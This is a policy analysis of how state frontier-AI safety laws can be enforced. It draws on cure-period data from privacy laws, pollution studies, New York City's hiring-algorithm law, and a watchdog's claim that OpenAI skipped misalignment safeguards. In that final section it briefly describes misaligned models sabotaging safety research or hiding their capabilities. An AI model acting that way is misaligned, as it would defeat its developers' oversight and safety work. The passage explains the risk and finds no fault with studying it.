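The model uses periods of unspecified length, treated here as years. Without a warning step, the chance of losing control in any one year is 18 percent. If the regulator warns violators first and prosecutes only those that fail to correct the problem, a firm has to make a mistake twice in the same year before it faces prosecution, and the chance falls to about 1.7 in a billion trillion. Restoring full compliance after a collapse would require a budget of more than $10 million.

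The argument assumes that the regulator inspects every firm in every period and that firms gain nothing by delaying compliance. Neither assumption fits breaches inside a frontier developer. Nyborg and Telle acknowledge that their conclusions may not hold if detection is unlikely or firms gain from delay. In the earlier example, the chance of detection is 10 percent and each quarter of delay saves $5 million. There are also only a few large frontier developers, so the number of small mistakes is unlikely to overwhelm an attorney general, although one long lawsuit against a rich company might.

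Their model fits a missing registration form much better. The state can check its own files for the form, and filing it late saves the developer almost nothing. A warning would get the form filed without spending money the attorney general needs for serious cases.

### Harrington's model of past violators

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why many companies comply even though regulators rarely inspect them and fines are low. His explanation was that regulators treat companies with a bad record more harshly. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes his model and reports a laboratory test of it.

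The regulator divides companies into two groups. It rarely inspects the good group, and it moves a company to the bad group if an inspector finds a violation. It inspects the bad group more often and fines violators there more heavily. A company can return to the good group if an inspector finds it in compliance.

In one version of the experiment, compliance cost 200 units of play money per round. The rules for the two groups were:

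| | Good group | Bad group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine per round | 10 | 150 |
| What an inspection can change | A violator moves to the bad group | A complier has a 90% chance of returning to the good group |

In the bad group, compliance costs 200 and the expected fine is 150, so a company that considers only the current round should violate. Complying is still worthwhile because it gives the company a 45 percent chance per round of returning to the good group, where it can violate at little cost. Economists call this effect leverage.

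The same incentives lead companies in the good group to violate. A company following the best strategy in this version would average five rounds of violations in the good group and just over two rounds of compliance in the bad group, so it would comply less than a third of the time.

The 114 participants, all Purdue University undergraduates, responded less sharply than predicted. In this version, the model predicts no compliance in the good group and full compliance in the bad group, but participants complied 11 percent of the time in the good group and 63 percent in the bad group. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's results may not hold if the regulator doesn't know how much compliance costs each company.

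The model supports an AI law that combines a mild response to a first breach with much closer inspection afterward. If inspections raised the detection probability from 10 percent to 50 percent, the strict fine needed to deter a second deliberate breach would fall from $50 million to $10 million. Closer inspection would help more than New York's higher maximum penalty for later violations.

However, closer inspection later does little to deter the first breach. At worst, the developer has to start spending $5 million a quarter on tests, as it would have done all along if it had obeyed the law. To offset the $50 million saved before notice, closer inspection would have to impose extra costs, such as several years of outside audits at the developer's expense.

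### Where fines stop working

Raising a fine above what a company can pay does not deter it any further. If the regulator had a 1 percent chance of detecting the skipped tests, the fine needed for deterrence would be $500 million under a strict penalty and $2 billion under an intent-based one, which could exceed a smaller developer's assets. Such a developer is "judgment-proof", meaning it would lose the same amount whether the fine was $1 billion or $10 billion.

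A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, describes evidence that some American corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets. If a subsidiary with $20 million trained the model in the example, its expected loss under a strict penalty would be at most $2 million a quarter, however large the fine. Current American penalties are too small for this to matter much, but it would if legislators raised the maximum to hundreds of millions of dollars.

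A breach can also save a developer much more than the cost of the tests. If testing delays launches and lets a rival win $100 million in business each quarter, the necessary fine rises to more than $1 billion under a strict penalty and $4 billion under an intent-based one. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that the race for market share distorts research spending at frontier developers, and they spend too little on safety research partly because rivals benefit from the results. He proposes requiring developers to carry insurance for catastrophic risks. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund his research.

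Reputation works in the other direction, because a company that breaks the law can lose customers, employees and investors as well as money. If *R* is the loss to its reputation when the breach becomes public, a strict penalty deters the breach if

*p*(*F* + *R*) ≥ *c*.

With a $1 million fine, the developer would have to expect a reputational loss of at least $49 million to have a financial incentive to comply. Under an intent-based penalty, that loss would have to be at least $199 million if it came only when the attorney general proved intent.

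A finding of intent probably damages a company's reputation more than a strict penalty does, because a strict penalty can follow from an accident. *Social Norms and Legal Design* concludes that fault-based rules tend to make better use of people's concern for their reputation and self-image than strict ones do. When the law relies on fines, the paper favors fault-based rules if convictions would be rare and proving fault is not too expensive, and strict liability otherwise. A frontier developer holds most of the evidence of its intent, so proof is likely to be expensive.

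If the attorney general publishes every notice, a developer that cures a breach in time avoids the fine but not the bad publicity. In the example, a reputational loss of $50 million would cancel the expected saving from waiting for notice. If notices are confidential, the developer avoids both the fine and the publicity. Reputation is also an incomplete incentive because, as Trout points out, a major accident would damage the whole industry's standing, and the company that caused it would bear only part of that damage.

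Companies can also respond to higher fines by becoming harder to catch. With a $50 million fine, the developer in the example would gain by cutting its detection probability from 10 to 5 percent if that cost less than $2.5 million a quarter. It might keep fewer logs or let fewer employees see launch decisions. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections or higher penalties can worsen a firm's environmental performance, because the firm spends more on making itself hard to inspect. More thorough inspections reduce that spending, so he recommends inspecting less often but more thoroughly.

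Heyes also describes a model by Kambhu in which firms hire lawyers to reduce their penalties. Stricter standards increase the penalties at stake, so violators spend more on lawyers and may clean up less.

### A model in which weak safety rules backfire

Rules can also backfire when every company obeys them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue from the final product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

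The simplest version of the model shows how a rule can reduce safety. Suppose each point of safety in the final product brings in $4 million, which the two companies always split equally. Each company's cost, in millions of dollars, is the square of the number of points it adds. These numbers are also invented.

| Rule | Points from the developer | Points from the specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
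|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Final product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | $3.6 million | $0.36 million |
| Developer must reach 1.1 and final product 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | $3.19 million | $3.19 million |

Without regulation, each company adds one point of safety. If the specialist alone must ensure that the product reaches 1.8 points, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist does only the minimum, so the product ends up less safe than without the rule. If the regulator also sets a minimum for the developer, neither company can leave the work to the other. Safety rises to 2.2 points, and both companies make more money than without regulation.

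In this model, "weak" means a low safety standard, not a low fine. Laufer and colleagues assume that penalties are strict enough to make companies always meet the standard, so there are no breaches to hide, detect or prove. The model therefore doesn't show that California's $1 million maximum fine will make AI less safe.

A legislature's choice of which company to regulate can affect how much safety work developers do. A law that put safety duties only on companies that adapt AI models could lead the original developers to do less. California and New York put their duties on the frontier developer. When a developer uses its own model internally, it can't leave the safety work to a separate company that adapts the model, so the main danger is that it will skip the work and expect nobody to find out.

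## What happened where regulators warned before they fined?

When privacy regulators in three American states sent companies a notice and gave them time to correct a breach, most of the companies made changes. This is limited evidence for cure periods because it doesn't show how many companies complied before receiving a notice. Three studies of environmental enforcement come closer to measuring that, and they suggest that warnings do little to deter violations unless companies expect closer inspection or fines to follow.

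State privacy laws are the closest comparison for state AI laws. State attorneys general enforce both, often against technology companies. The privacy laws in California, Connecticut and Oregon each started with a mandatory cure period that later expired.

### California's first year

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents find out what information a company has collected about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. The state's attorney general began enforcing it on 1 July 2020 and at first had to give companies 30 days to cure a violation before suing. A company that failed to cure it could owe up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional (Hutnik and Schneider, 2021, *CCPA Update*). The basic penalty therefore required no proof of intent.

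In July 2021, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75 percent of the businesses that had received a notice had complied within 30 days. The other 25 percent were either under investigation or still had time left, according to MediaPost's *Most Companies Cure California Privacy Violations After Notices, AG Says*. The compliance rate among businesses whose 30 days had ended was therefore probably higher than 75 percent. If, for example, 15 of every 100 businesses still had time left, 75 of the remaining 85 would have complied, or 88 percent.

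But Bonta's office refused to disclose how many notices it had sent, so outsiders can't tell whether 75 percent meant 30 companies or 300. The office published 27 examples without naming the companies. In one, a dating platform had no "do not sell my personal information" link on its homepage and added one after receiving notice. In another, a social media app had ignored people's requests to see or delete their data. It answered the outstanding requests and changed its system to answer future ones on time.

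The second example shows that a cure can include making up for past failures. In a list of examples reproduced in Reflectiz's *CCPA Enforcement Case Examples*, the attorney general warns that curing a violation "may require more than just starting to comply with the law". But adding a link would not have recovered any personal data the dating platform had already sold.

Hutnik and Schneider noted that none of the companies in the published examples paid a penalty. Compliance Week (2021) reported that California had not publicly announced any fines after a year of enforcement.

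### Sephora and the end of the cure period

California's first public penalty went to Sephora, a cosmetics retailer that allegedly missed the 30-day deadline to fix violations. In June 2021, the attorney general's office checked whether large retailers' websites honored the Global Privacy Control, a browser setting people use to tell every website they visit not to sell their data. The office notified Sephora of several alleged violations and opened a broader investigation when the company did not fix them in time, according to Haynes Boone's *California Attorney General Announces First Enforcement Action Under CCPA*. In August 2022, Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million and change its practices.

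Sephora did not admit liability. The Fashion Law's *Sephora to Pay $1.2 Million to Settle California Consumer Privacy Act Action* reported that the company objected to the law's definition of a "sale" because it covered common technology such as cookies, which Sephora used to recommend products. A cure period can resolve a case quickly when the company accepts that it broke the law, but it is less useful when the company thinks the regulator has misread the law, because correcting the breach would mean giving up the argument. A frontier developer that disagrees with an attorney general about whether a model's deception was "materially" dangerous would also have to choose between correcting the breach and defending its reading of the law.

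The settlement gave other retailers a strong reason to respond to notices, but much less reason to comply before receiving one. California Attorney General Bonta said he sent new notices, on the day he announced the settlement, to other businesses that had allegedly ignored the same browser setting. They too had 30 days to fix the problem without paying anything.

The mandatory cure period ended on 1 January 2023, and the state's privacy agency could then decide whether to offer one, according to Inside Privacy's *California's Office of the Attorney General Posts 13 New CCPA Investigations* (2022). The dating platform with no opt-out link had paid nothing. The mobile game maker Jam City later agreed to pay $1.4 million over similar allegations that it gave players no way to opt out of the sale of their data, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $1.4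 Million Settlement with Mobile App Gaming Company* (2025).

Lowenstein (2026) lists two other settlements. The streaming service Sling TV paid $530,000 over hard-to-find opt-out methods. Another company paid $1.55 million, partly because a misconfigured opt-out tool kept transmitting data about people who had used it. Cure periods are meant to let companies fix honest mistakes like that misconfiguration without a penalty.

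These payments made a first breach more expensive, but they don't show whether more companies now obey the law. California also gained a second privacy regulator during these years, so even a clear improvement in compliance could have had several causes.

### Cure notices in Connecticut and Oregon

Connecticut's privacy law took effect in July 2023. Until the end of 2024, the attorney general had to give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he thought a cure was possible. The state can seek up to $5,000 for each willful violation, so this penalty, unlike California's, depends on the company's state of mind.

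Connecticut's legislature ordered the attorney general to report how many violations companies had cured in the first six months. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024) doesn't give a number, and the office couldn't say with certainty how many companies had fully corrected their violations. It had sent more than a dozen cure notices, ten of them about privacy policies. It found most of the responses encouraging, but every case needed more follow-up. Some companies had solved only part of the problem, and some policies raised new questions, for example about how the company handled sensitive data.

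A cure rate depends on who decides that a violation is cured and how closely they look. If a company rewrites its privacy policy within 60 days, a regulator who reads only the policy will count the violation as cured, and could miss a broken deletion tool that a test would reveal.

By the end of 2024, the Connecticut Attorney General's office had sent more than two dozen cure notices in three rounds of checks on privacy policies. Nearly all the companies that received them had taken steps to comply, according to the office's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025). But the office was still finding "glaring facial deficiencies" in other companies' policies, including some that had not been updated for years. The earlier notices had apparently had little effect on those companies.

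Connecticut's first settlement under the law also involved a missed deadline. The attorney general sent the ticket seller TicketNetwork a cure notice on 9 November 2023, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025). The company's privacy policy was hard to read and left out important rights, and some of the tools for exercising those rights didn't work. The 60 days ended on 8 January 2024, but the company didn't fix the problems until December 2024. It settled for $85,000 in July 2025. Because it had left the problems unfixed for more than a year after the notice, it would have struggled to argue that the violation wasn't willful.

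From July 2024 until the end of 2025, Oregon gave companies 30 days to fix privacy violations. In the first six months, its Privacy Unit opened and closed 21 cases that involved cure letters, and most companies responded quickly, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025). The unit had only two full-time lawyers and two analysts at the time. This supports the argument that notices require few resources. By comparison, the Sephora case alone took 14 months from the first checks to the settlement.

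The department's second *Enforcement Report* (2025) describes how it found violations in the first year. Consumers sent 214 complaints through its website, and 130 of them concerned the privacy law. Of those, 39 were excluded because the law exempted the organization or the data. The remaining 91 led to 38 completed cases with cure letters. Some of the other complaints were duplicates or still open, and some involved companies that were already complying or were too small for the law to apply.

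The department doesn't report what share of the companies cured their violations. It does report that more than a year after the law took effect, many companies named in consumer complaints were still not telling consumers exactly which other organizations had received their data, a disclosure the law requires.

Oregon's method depends on consumers noticing a problem. The most common complaint was about deleting data, because people know when a company ignores their request. They are less likely to notice when a company deletes the data in their account but keeps a marketing profile they never see. The Privacy Unit found that when companies told consumers to download or delete their own data, the tools often left out such profiles.

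### Warnings about late reports

Connecticut's experience with data breaches is even more relevant to AI because it concerns companies that report incidents late. A separate law requires a company to notify the attorney general and affected residents within 60 days of discovering a breach. The attorney general's office reviews every report, and by early 2024 it had started sending warning letters about long delays.

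The Connecticut Attorney General's office received more than 1,830 breach reports in 2025 and sent 63 warning letters for late ones, according to its *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026). Late reports were clearly still keeping the office busy after about two years of warnings. This doesn't prove that the letters failed, because a company warned in 2024 may have reported its next breach on time, and many of the companies warned in 2025 may never have had a breach before. But the letters had not persuaded all other companies to report promptly.

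The office has also demanded payments for the longest delays:

| Company | Breach | Notice given | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nextiva (internet phone service) | January 2020 | September 2023 | $15,000 |
| Horne (professional services) | December 2021 | January 2024 | $15,000 |
| Omni Healthcare | January 2024 | April 2025 | $105,000 |

The first two dates in the "notice given" column are when the companies told affected people, and the third is when Omni told the attorney general. If Omni discovered the ransomware attack on the day it happened, its report was 386 days late. On that assumption, the payment came to about $270 per day of delay, which is a small amount for a company that wants to keep an incident quiet.

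These violations of the reporting law could not be cured, because the people affected had already gone months without knowing to protect themselves from identity theft. The attorney general also maintains that the 60 days start when a company notices suspicious activity, not when it finishes working out which data was taken, so a company can't delay its deadline by investigating slowly. California's 15-day deadline for AI incidents raises the same problem.

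The letters also make it harder for a company to claim ignorance the next time, as the FDA's letter to Park did. The office warned that a company that receives one and later reports another breach late may face a higher penalty for a willful violation.

### Why a high cure rate doesn't prove deterrence

A cure rate measures what companies do after the regulator has caught them. Deterrence is about how many companies obey the law without being caught. The same cure rate can occur in an industry where most companies break the law and in one where almost none do, as these invented numbers show:

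| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered by the law | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In breach before any notices | 600 | 20 |
| Receive a notice | 20 | 20 |
| Cure in time | 15 | 15 |
| Cure rate | 75% | 75% |
| Still in breach afterward | 585 | 5 |

A regulator in either industry could truthfully say that three-quarters of the companies it notified had complied, but in industry A the notices reduced the share of companies in breach from 60 percent to 58.5 percent.

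The cure rate can be very high even if the law deters nobody. The developer in the previous section's example saved $50 million, on average, by skipping its tests until it received notice and then curing the breach. If every company did this, the cure rate would be 100 percent, but no company would comply until a regulator wrote to it.

Regulators also don't choose which companies to warn at random. Connecticut's notices mostly concerned privacy policies, which anyone can read online and a lawyer can rewrite in a few days. The cure rate could be much lower for breaches that are hidden or expensive to fix, but this would barely change a regulator's overall rate if it sent few notices about them.

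To measure deterrence, a researcher would have to check a random sample of the companies covered by the law, including those that had never received a notice. Researchers have done this kind of outside check on employers under New York City's law on hiring algorithms. For a cure period, the most useful comparison would be compliance just before and just after it expired.

Even that comparison would be difficult in Connecticut and Oregon, because companies lost the right to correct violations without penalty at the same time as they gained a new duty. Connecticut's cure period ended at the start of 2025, on the same day that companies had to start obeying browser signals like the Global Privacy Control. Oregon introduced the same requirement when its cure period expired on 1 January 2026, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Quarterly Enforcement Report* (2025). A researcher could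 avoid part of this problem by looking only at older duties, such as publishing a clear privacy policy, but companies may have rewritten their policies because of the new requirement.

The privacy record supports a narrower argument for notices. Some companies don't know what the law requires, and a letter can fix that quickly. Connecticut found that some companies improved their policies beyond what the notice had asked for. Some also said they were too small for the law to cover them but made changes anyway because they hoped to grow. A company looking for the cheapest way to break the law would have had no reason to do either.

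### What fines and warnings did to polluters

Environmental economists have studied deterrence more directly, because American paper mills measure the pollution they discharge into water and regularly report it to regulators. Researchers can therefore see violations at mills that nobody has warned or fined.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, compared how fines and non-monetary sanctions, such as formal notices, affected violations at mills. They found that one additional fine reduced the violation rate among mills in the same state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the improvement came from mills that had not paid the fine but had learned that the regulator was willing to impose one. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

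This is the best evidence of the three against relying on warnings, but regulators don't fine mills at random. They may fine a mill after an unusually bad year, when its violations would have fallen even without a fine. A state that starts fining mills may also start inspecting them more often, which would make the fines look more effective than they were. Regulators probably use warnings for smaller problems, where there is less room for improvement. And because mills measure their own pollution, a fine could lead some to underreport it rather than reduce it, although false reporting is a crime.

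Eckert (2004), in *Inspections, Warnings, and Compliance*, studied petroleum storage sites in the Canadian province of Manitoba, where regulators usually answered violations with warnings rather than prosecutions. She found that inspections made a site less likely to violate the rules later, but the effect was small. She also found signs that inspectors paid more attention to sites with a poor record. A warning could therefore burden the owner even without a fine, because it could bring the inspector back sooner, which is the mechanism in Harrington's model.

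The main difficulty in Eckert's study is that inspectors tend to visit the sites they suspect. A simple comparison would find more violations at frequently inspected sites and could make inspections look useless or even harmful. Inspectors also have no record of violations at sites they haven't visited. Because warnings and inspections came together, it is hard to separate the effect of the warning letter from that of the visit.

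*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studied the effect of raising penalties for repeat violators. Under American air pollution law, the EPA can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations a "high priority violator", which exposes it to closer scrutiny and larger fines. The study modeled how plants decide whether to invest in equipment that reduces pollution, and estimated the burden that the investment, the fines and the designation each place on them. When it simulated penalties that did not depend on a plant's record, with total fines held constant, the damage from pollution rose by 164 percent.

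Nobody has observed that alternative system, so the result depends on the model's assumptions about how plants behave, including that managers look ahead and understand that a violation today will make the next one more expensive. If they don't, escalation would deter them less than the simulation suggests. The study also doesn't show that the first violation should carry no penalty. It compares penalties that escalate with penalties that don't, and a regulator can start the escalation with a small fine.

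The studies cover different industries and use different methods, but their results are consistent. Companies seem to respond to warnings mainly because of what they expect to happen if they don't. That would also explain why so many companies answered cure notices in California and Connecticut, where ignoring one could lead to an investigation and a payment.

### How well the results apply to frontier AI

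There are far fewer frontier AI developers than retailers or paper mills, so every developer would hear about the first penalty within hours. The effect Shimshack and Ward found, in which fining one company changed the behavior of others, could therefore be strong in AI. But the mills presumably thought the fine was worth avoiding, and California's $1 million maximum is too low to deter a developer that would save several million through a breach.

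Small numbers also make cure rates almost meaningless. If an attorney general warned four developers and three corrected their breaches, the cure rate would be 75 percent, the same as California's in 2021. If only two of the four did, it would be 50 percent.

Frontier developers are also better informed than many of the companies that received privacy notices. Connecticut wrote to companies in retail, fitness and home improvement, some of which had never mentioned the state's privacy law in their policies. Large frontier developers have lawyers who follow AI bills, and some developers tried to influence the laws that now regulate them. They may still misunderstand an unclear definition, but they would probably know about the duty before receiving a notice. Informing companies was the main benefit of the privacy notices, and that benefit would therefore be smaller for frontier developers.

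The biggest difference between these cases and AI safety is how easily an enforcer can see a breach. A privacy regulator can open a website and click on the opt-out link, and an inspector can visit a storage tank, but an enforcer can't see from outside whether a developer ran a security test before using a model internally. Connecticut had a milder version of this problem when it began enforcing new privacy protections for children. In the first year, it sent only two violation notices under those rules and relied more on requests for information. It explained that many of the issues were complex, weren't visible on the surface and were "not easily 'fixed'". For example, investigators had to test a game company's apps to find software commonly used for targeted advertising.

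Escalating penalties also deter less when violations are rarely detected. The developer in the earlier example violates the rule for an average of 10 quarters before it receives its first notice. If it cures that breach and later starts again, with the same 10 percent chance of being caught each quarter, it continues for another 10 quarters on average before it faces the higher penalty for a repeat violation. Together, the two periods average five years, during which the developer would probably have replaced its models several times.

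Warnings and escalation are both harder to use when the rules keep changing. Connecticut's legislature amended its privacy law before it took effect and has expanded it since, which gave the attorney general new duties to explain and made new notices more reasonable. AI laws are likely to change at least as often, and a developer can also rewrite its own framework. Suppose an attorney general warns a developer in 2027 for skipping a promised test, and the developer replaces that promise in 2028. If it breaks the new promise, it will argue that this is a first violation of a new duty rather than a repeat.

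## Which breaches by AI developers can a regulator detect?

A regulator can easily see that a public document is missing, but the evidence of most other breaches by AI developers is inside the company. Dropping proof of intent makes a case easier to win, but it doesn't help the regulator find the breach or prove that it happened.

| Breach | What an outsider can see | What a strict penalty saves the enforcer from proving | What the enforcer must still find and prove |
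|---|---|---|---|
| Missing public document | That the document isn't there | That the company knew it was due | That the law applied to the company |
| Departure from the developer's own framework, including risky internal use | The promise | That anyone knew about the departure | What the company did and what the promise meant |
| Unreported incident | Usually nothing, unless it harmed an outsider | That someone chose to hide it | That it happened, that it met the legal definition and when the company discovered it |
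| False statement | The statement | That the speaker knew it was false | The internal facts that contradict it |

A strict penalty helps most with the breaches that are easiest to detect. Suppose the penalty is $1 million and an attorney general who has to prove intent succeeds in a quarter of cases. If a developer fails to publish its framework, someone will almost certainly notice, so the expected penalty is about $1 million without an intent requirement and $250,000 with one. For a breach on the developer's own computers that has a 1 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $10,000 without the requirement and $2,500 with it. Dropping the requirement quadruples the expected penalty in both cases, but adds about $750,000 for the visible breach and only $7,500 for the hidden one.

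### What outsiders can see

Anyone with a web browser can check whether a large frontier developer has published its framework. The attorney general still has to show that the developer exceeded the computing and revenue thresholds, but so few companies are near them that this should rarely be difficult.

The public can read a developer's promise to test every model but can't watch the tests. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that SB 53 relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is hardest for models that a company uses only internally. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn that companies may use their most advanced systems this way for long periods without outside regulators knowing. Under a strict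 penalty, the attorney general can easily prove from a company's test records that it skipped a promised test before internal use, but first needs a reason to ask for those records.

A failure to report an incident is even harder to detect than a late report. The state at least learns from a late report that something happened. When a developer files no report, the state can't tell from its files whether there was an incident to report.

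A regulator may need internal records to detect that a public statement is false. In the earlier example, anyone could read the developer's announcement that it had completed every promised test, but only someone with the test log could know that one had crashed. Because of the good-faith exception, the attorney general may also need the messages of the employee who wrote the announcement, to show that she never checked it.

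### A strict penalty for hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's law on hiring algorithms is a good test of strict penalties because its main duty, publishing a document, should be the easiest kind to enforce. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers from using certain software to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias in the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software on them.

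The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The law doesn't require intent, knowledge or carelessness, and it gives no time to correct a breach.

The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same program to score résumés. One interviews whoever scores highest, while the other gives more weight to a recruiter's notes. If neither posts an audit, only the first has broken the law, but a regulator couldn't tell that from their websites.

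The first employer owes a penalty even if its managers honestly believed the law didn't apply to them. But the city has to prove how much weight the score carried, which it can learn only from the employer's records and recruiters.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how much an outsider could learn. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might.

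| Employers searched | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law. Wright and colleagues explain why these numbers aren't evidence of mass disobedience. An employer with no posted audit might be breaking the law, but it also might not use such software, might use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or might have posted the audit where the students didn't find it. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but can't identify any that don't.

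For example, the students could not find an audit report for 253 employers with open jobs in the city. If 40 percent of those employers used software that the law covers, about 100 were in breach, but if 2 percent did, only about five were. The students could not tell from the missing reports how many employers were in breach.

Emailing employers didn't settle the matter. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and another had stopped using the software for jobs in the city, which is one way to comply. The sample was also limited to employers likely to recruit Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices sent only to applicants.

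Some employers may have had a strong reason to hide their results. Auditors calculate an "impact ratio" by dividing the rate at which software selects one group by the rate for the most selected group. In the city's example, software selects 44 percent of Black applicants and 52 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of illegal discrimination, though it isn't proof. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market fall below that level.

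The software that employers reported on may have been fairer than average. But auditors also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. An employer with a bad result may risk the city's penalty, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year, rather than give lawyers evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that could cost far more. A frontier developer faces a similar choice if an honest report would lead to an investigation or a delayed launch.

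### What the state found when it checked the city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how New York City enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Applicants have no reason to complain if they don't know that software rejected them.

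People who wanted to complain had trouble reaching the right office. When the state's auditors called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring software, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

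The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the independence of a company's auditor, the data and where the company had posted the results. Nobody had proved these violations, but the gap suggests that the department missed many problems in documents that were already public. It had made little use of the city's technology office, which could have helped.

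The department had taken the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with posted audits. The list therefore covered companies that had at least tried to comply and left out employers that had posted nothing. If a regulator looks for breaches only in published documents, a company that publishes nothing may face less scrutiny than one that publishes a flawed audit.

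The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. But few complaints and a review of 32 companies could not have revealed widespread violations. The department accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, create a process for finding violations without them or fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified.

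It is unclear how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues say the law gave it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt say the department could enforce the law proactively but rarely did. The law lets the city sue to correct violations but doesn't explicitly let it demand an employer's records.

A legislature could fix part of this problem by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such software. An employer that said nothing would then be in breach, and one that lied would have made a false statement. New York's disclosure statements for large frontier developers work similarly, although they identify the developers and don't reveal what happens inside them.

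### The Midas Project's claim against OpenAI

In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group had no access to OpenAI's systems, so its claim shows that an outsider can identify a possible breach from public documents.

When OpenAI released the model, it said it was treating it as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so at a launch. In its published *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued the framework also required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place.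 A misaligned model might act against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI wrote that it was monitoring models used inside the company, but that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. It didn't consider this a breach because, it said, the framework required such safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

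At least one outside reader had understood the framework much as the Midas Project did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that High cybersecurity capabilities trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but adds "probably". The post gives some support to both sides, since it doesn't mention autonomy as a condition but is tentative about the rule. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on social media that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

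What an attorney general would have to prove depends on whose reading a court accepts:

- **The Midas Project's reading.** The attorney general would have to prove that OpenAI treated the model as High and lacked the required safeguards. OpenAI has published the first fact, and its comments about monitoring are strong evidence of the second.
- **OpenAI's reading.** The attorney general would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that it didn't. But the company also admitted that it had no robust test for this ability and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks performed through a computer's command line.

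The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't definitively rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier and less capable model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That is a reasonable criticism, but it would not win a lawsuit on its own. The state has to prove the breach, and if nobody can measure the ability reliably, the attorney general may be unable to prove that the model had it. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by promising to apply the safeguards unless it could rule out long-range autonomy. It applied that kind of rule to cybersecurity, treating the model as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

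A strict penalty would still help the attorney general considerably. If the court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could owe up to $1 million per violation even if its executives sincerely believed that the safeguards weren't required. If the penalty required intent, OpenAI could use its published explanation of the clause as evidence that it hadn't knowingly broken its promise. Sincerity would matter more if the attorney general sued over a statement that OpenAI had followed its framework, because the good-faith exception would protect a sincere statement based on a reasonable reading.

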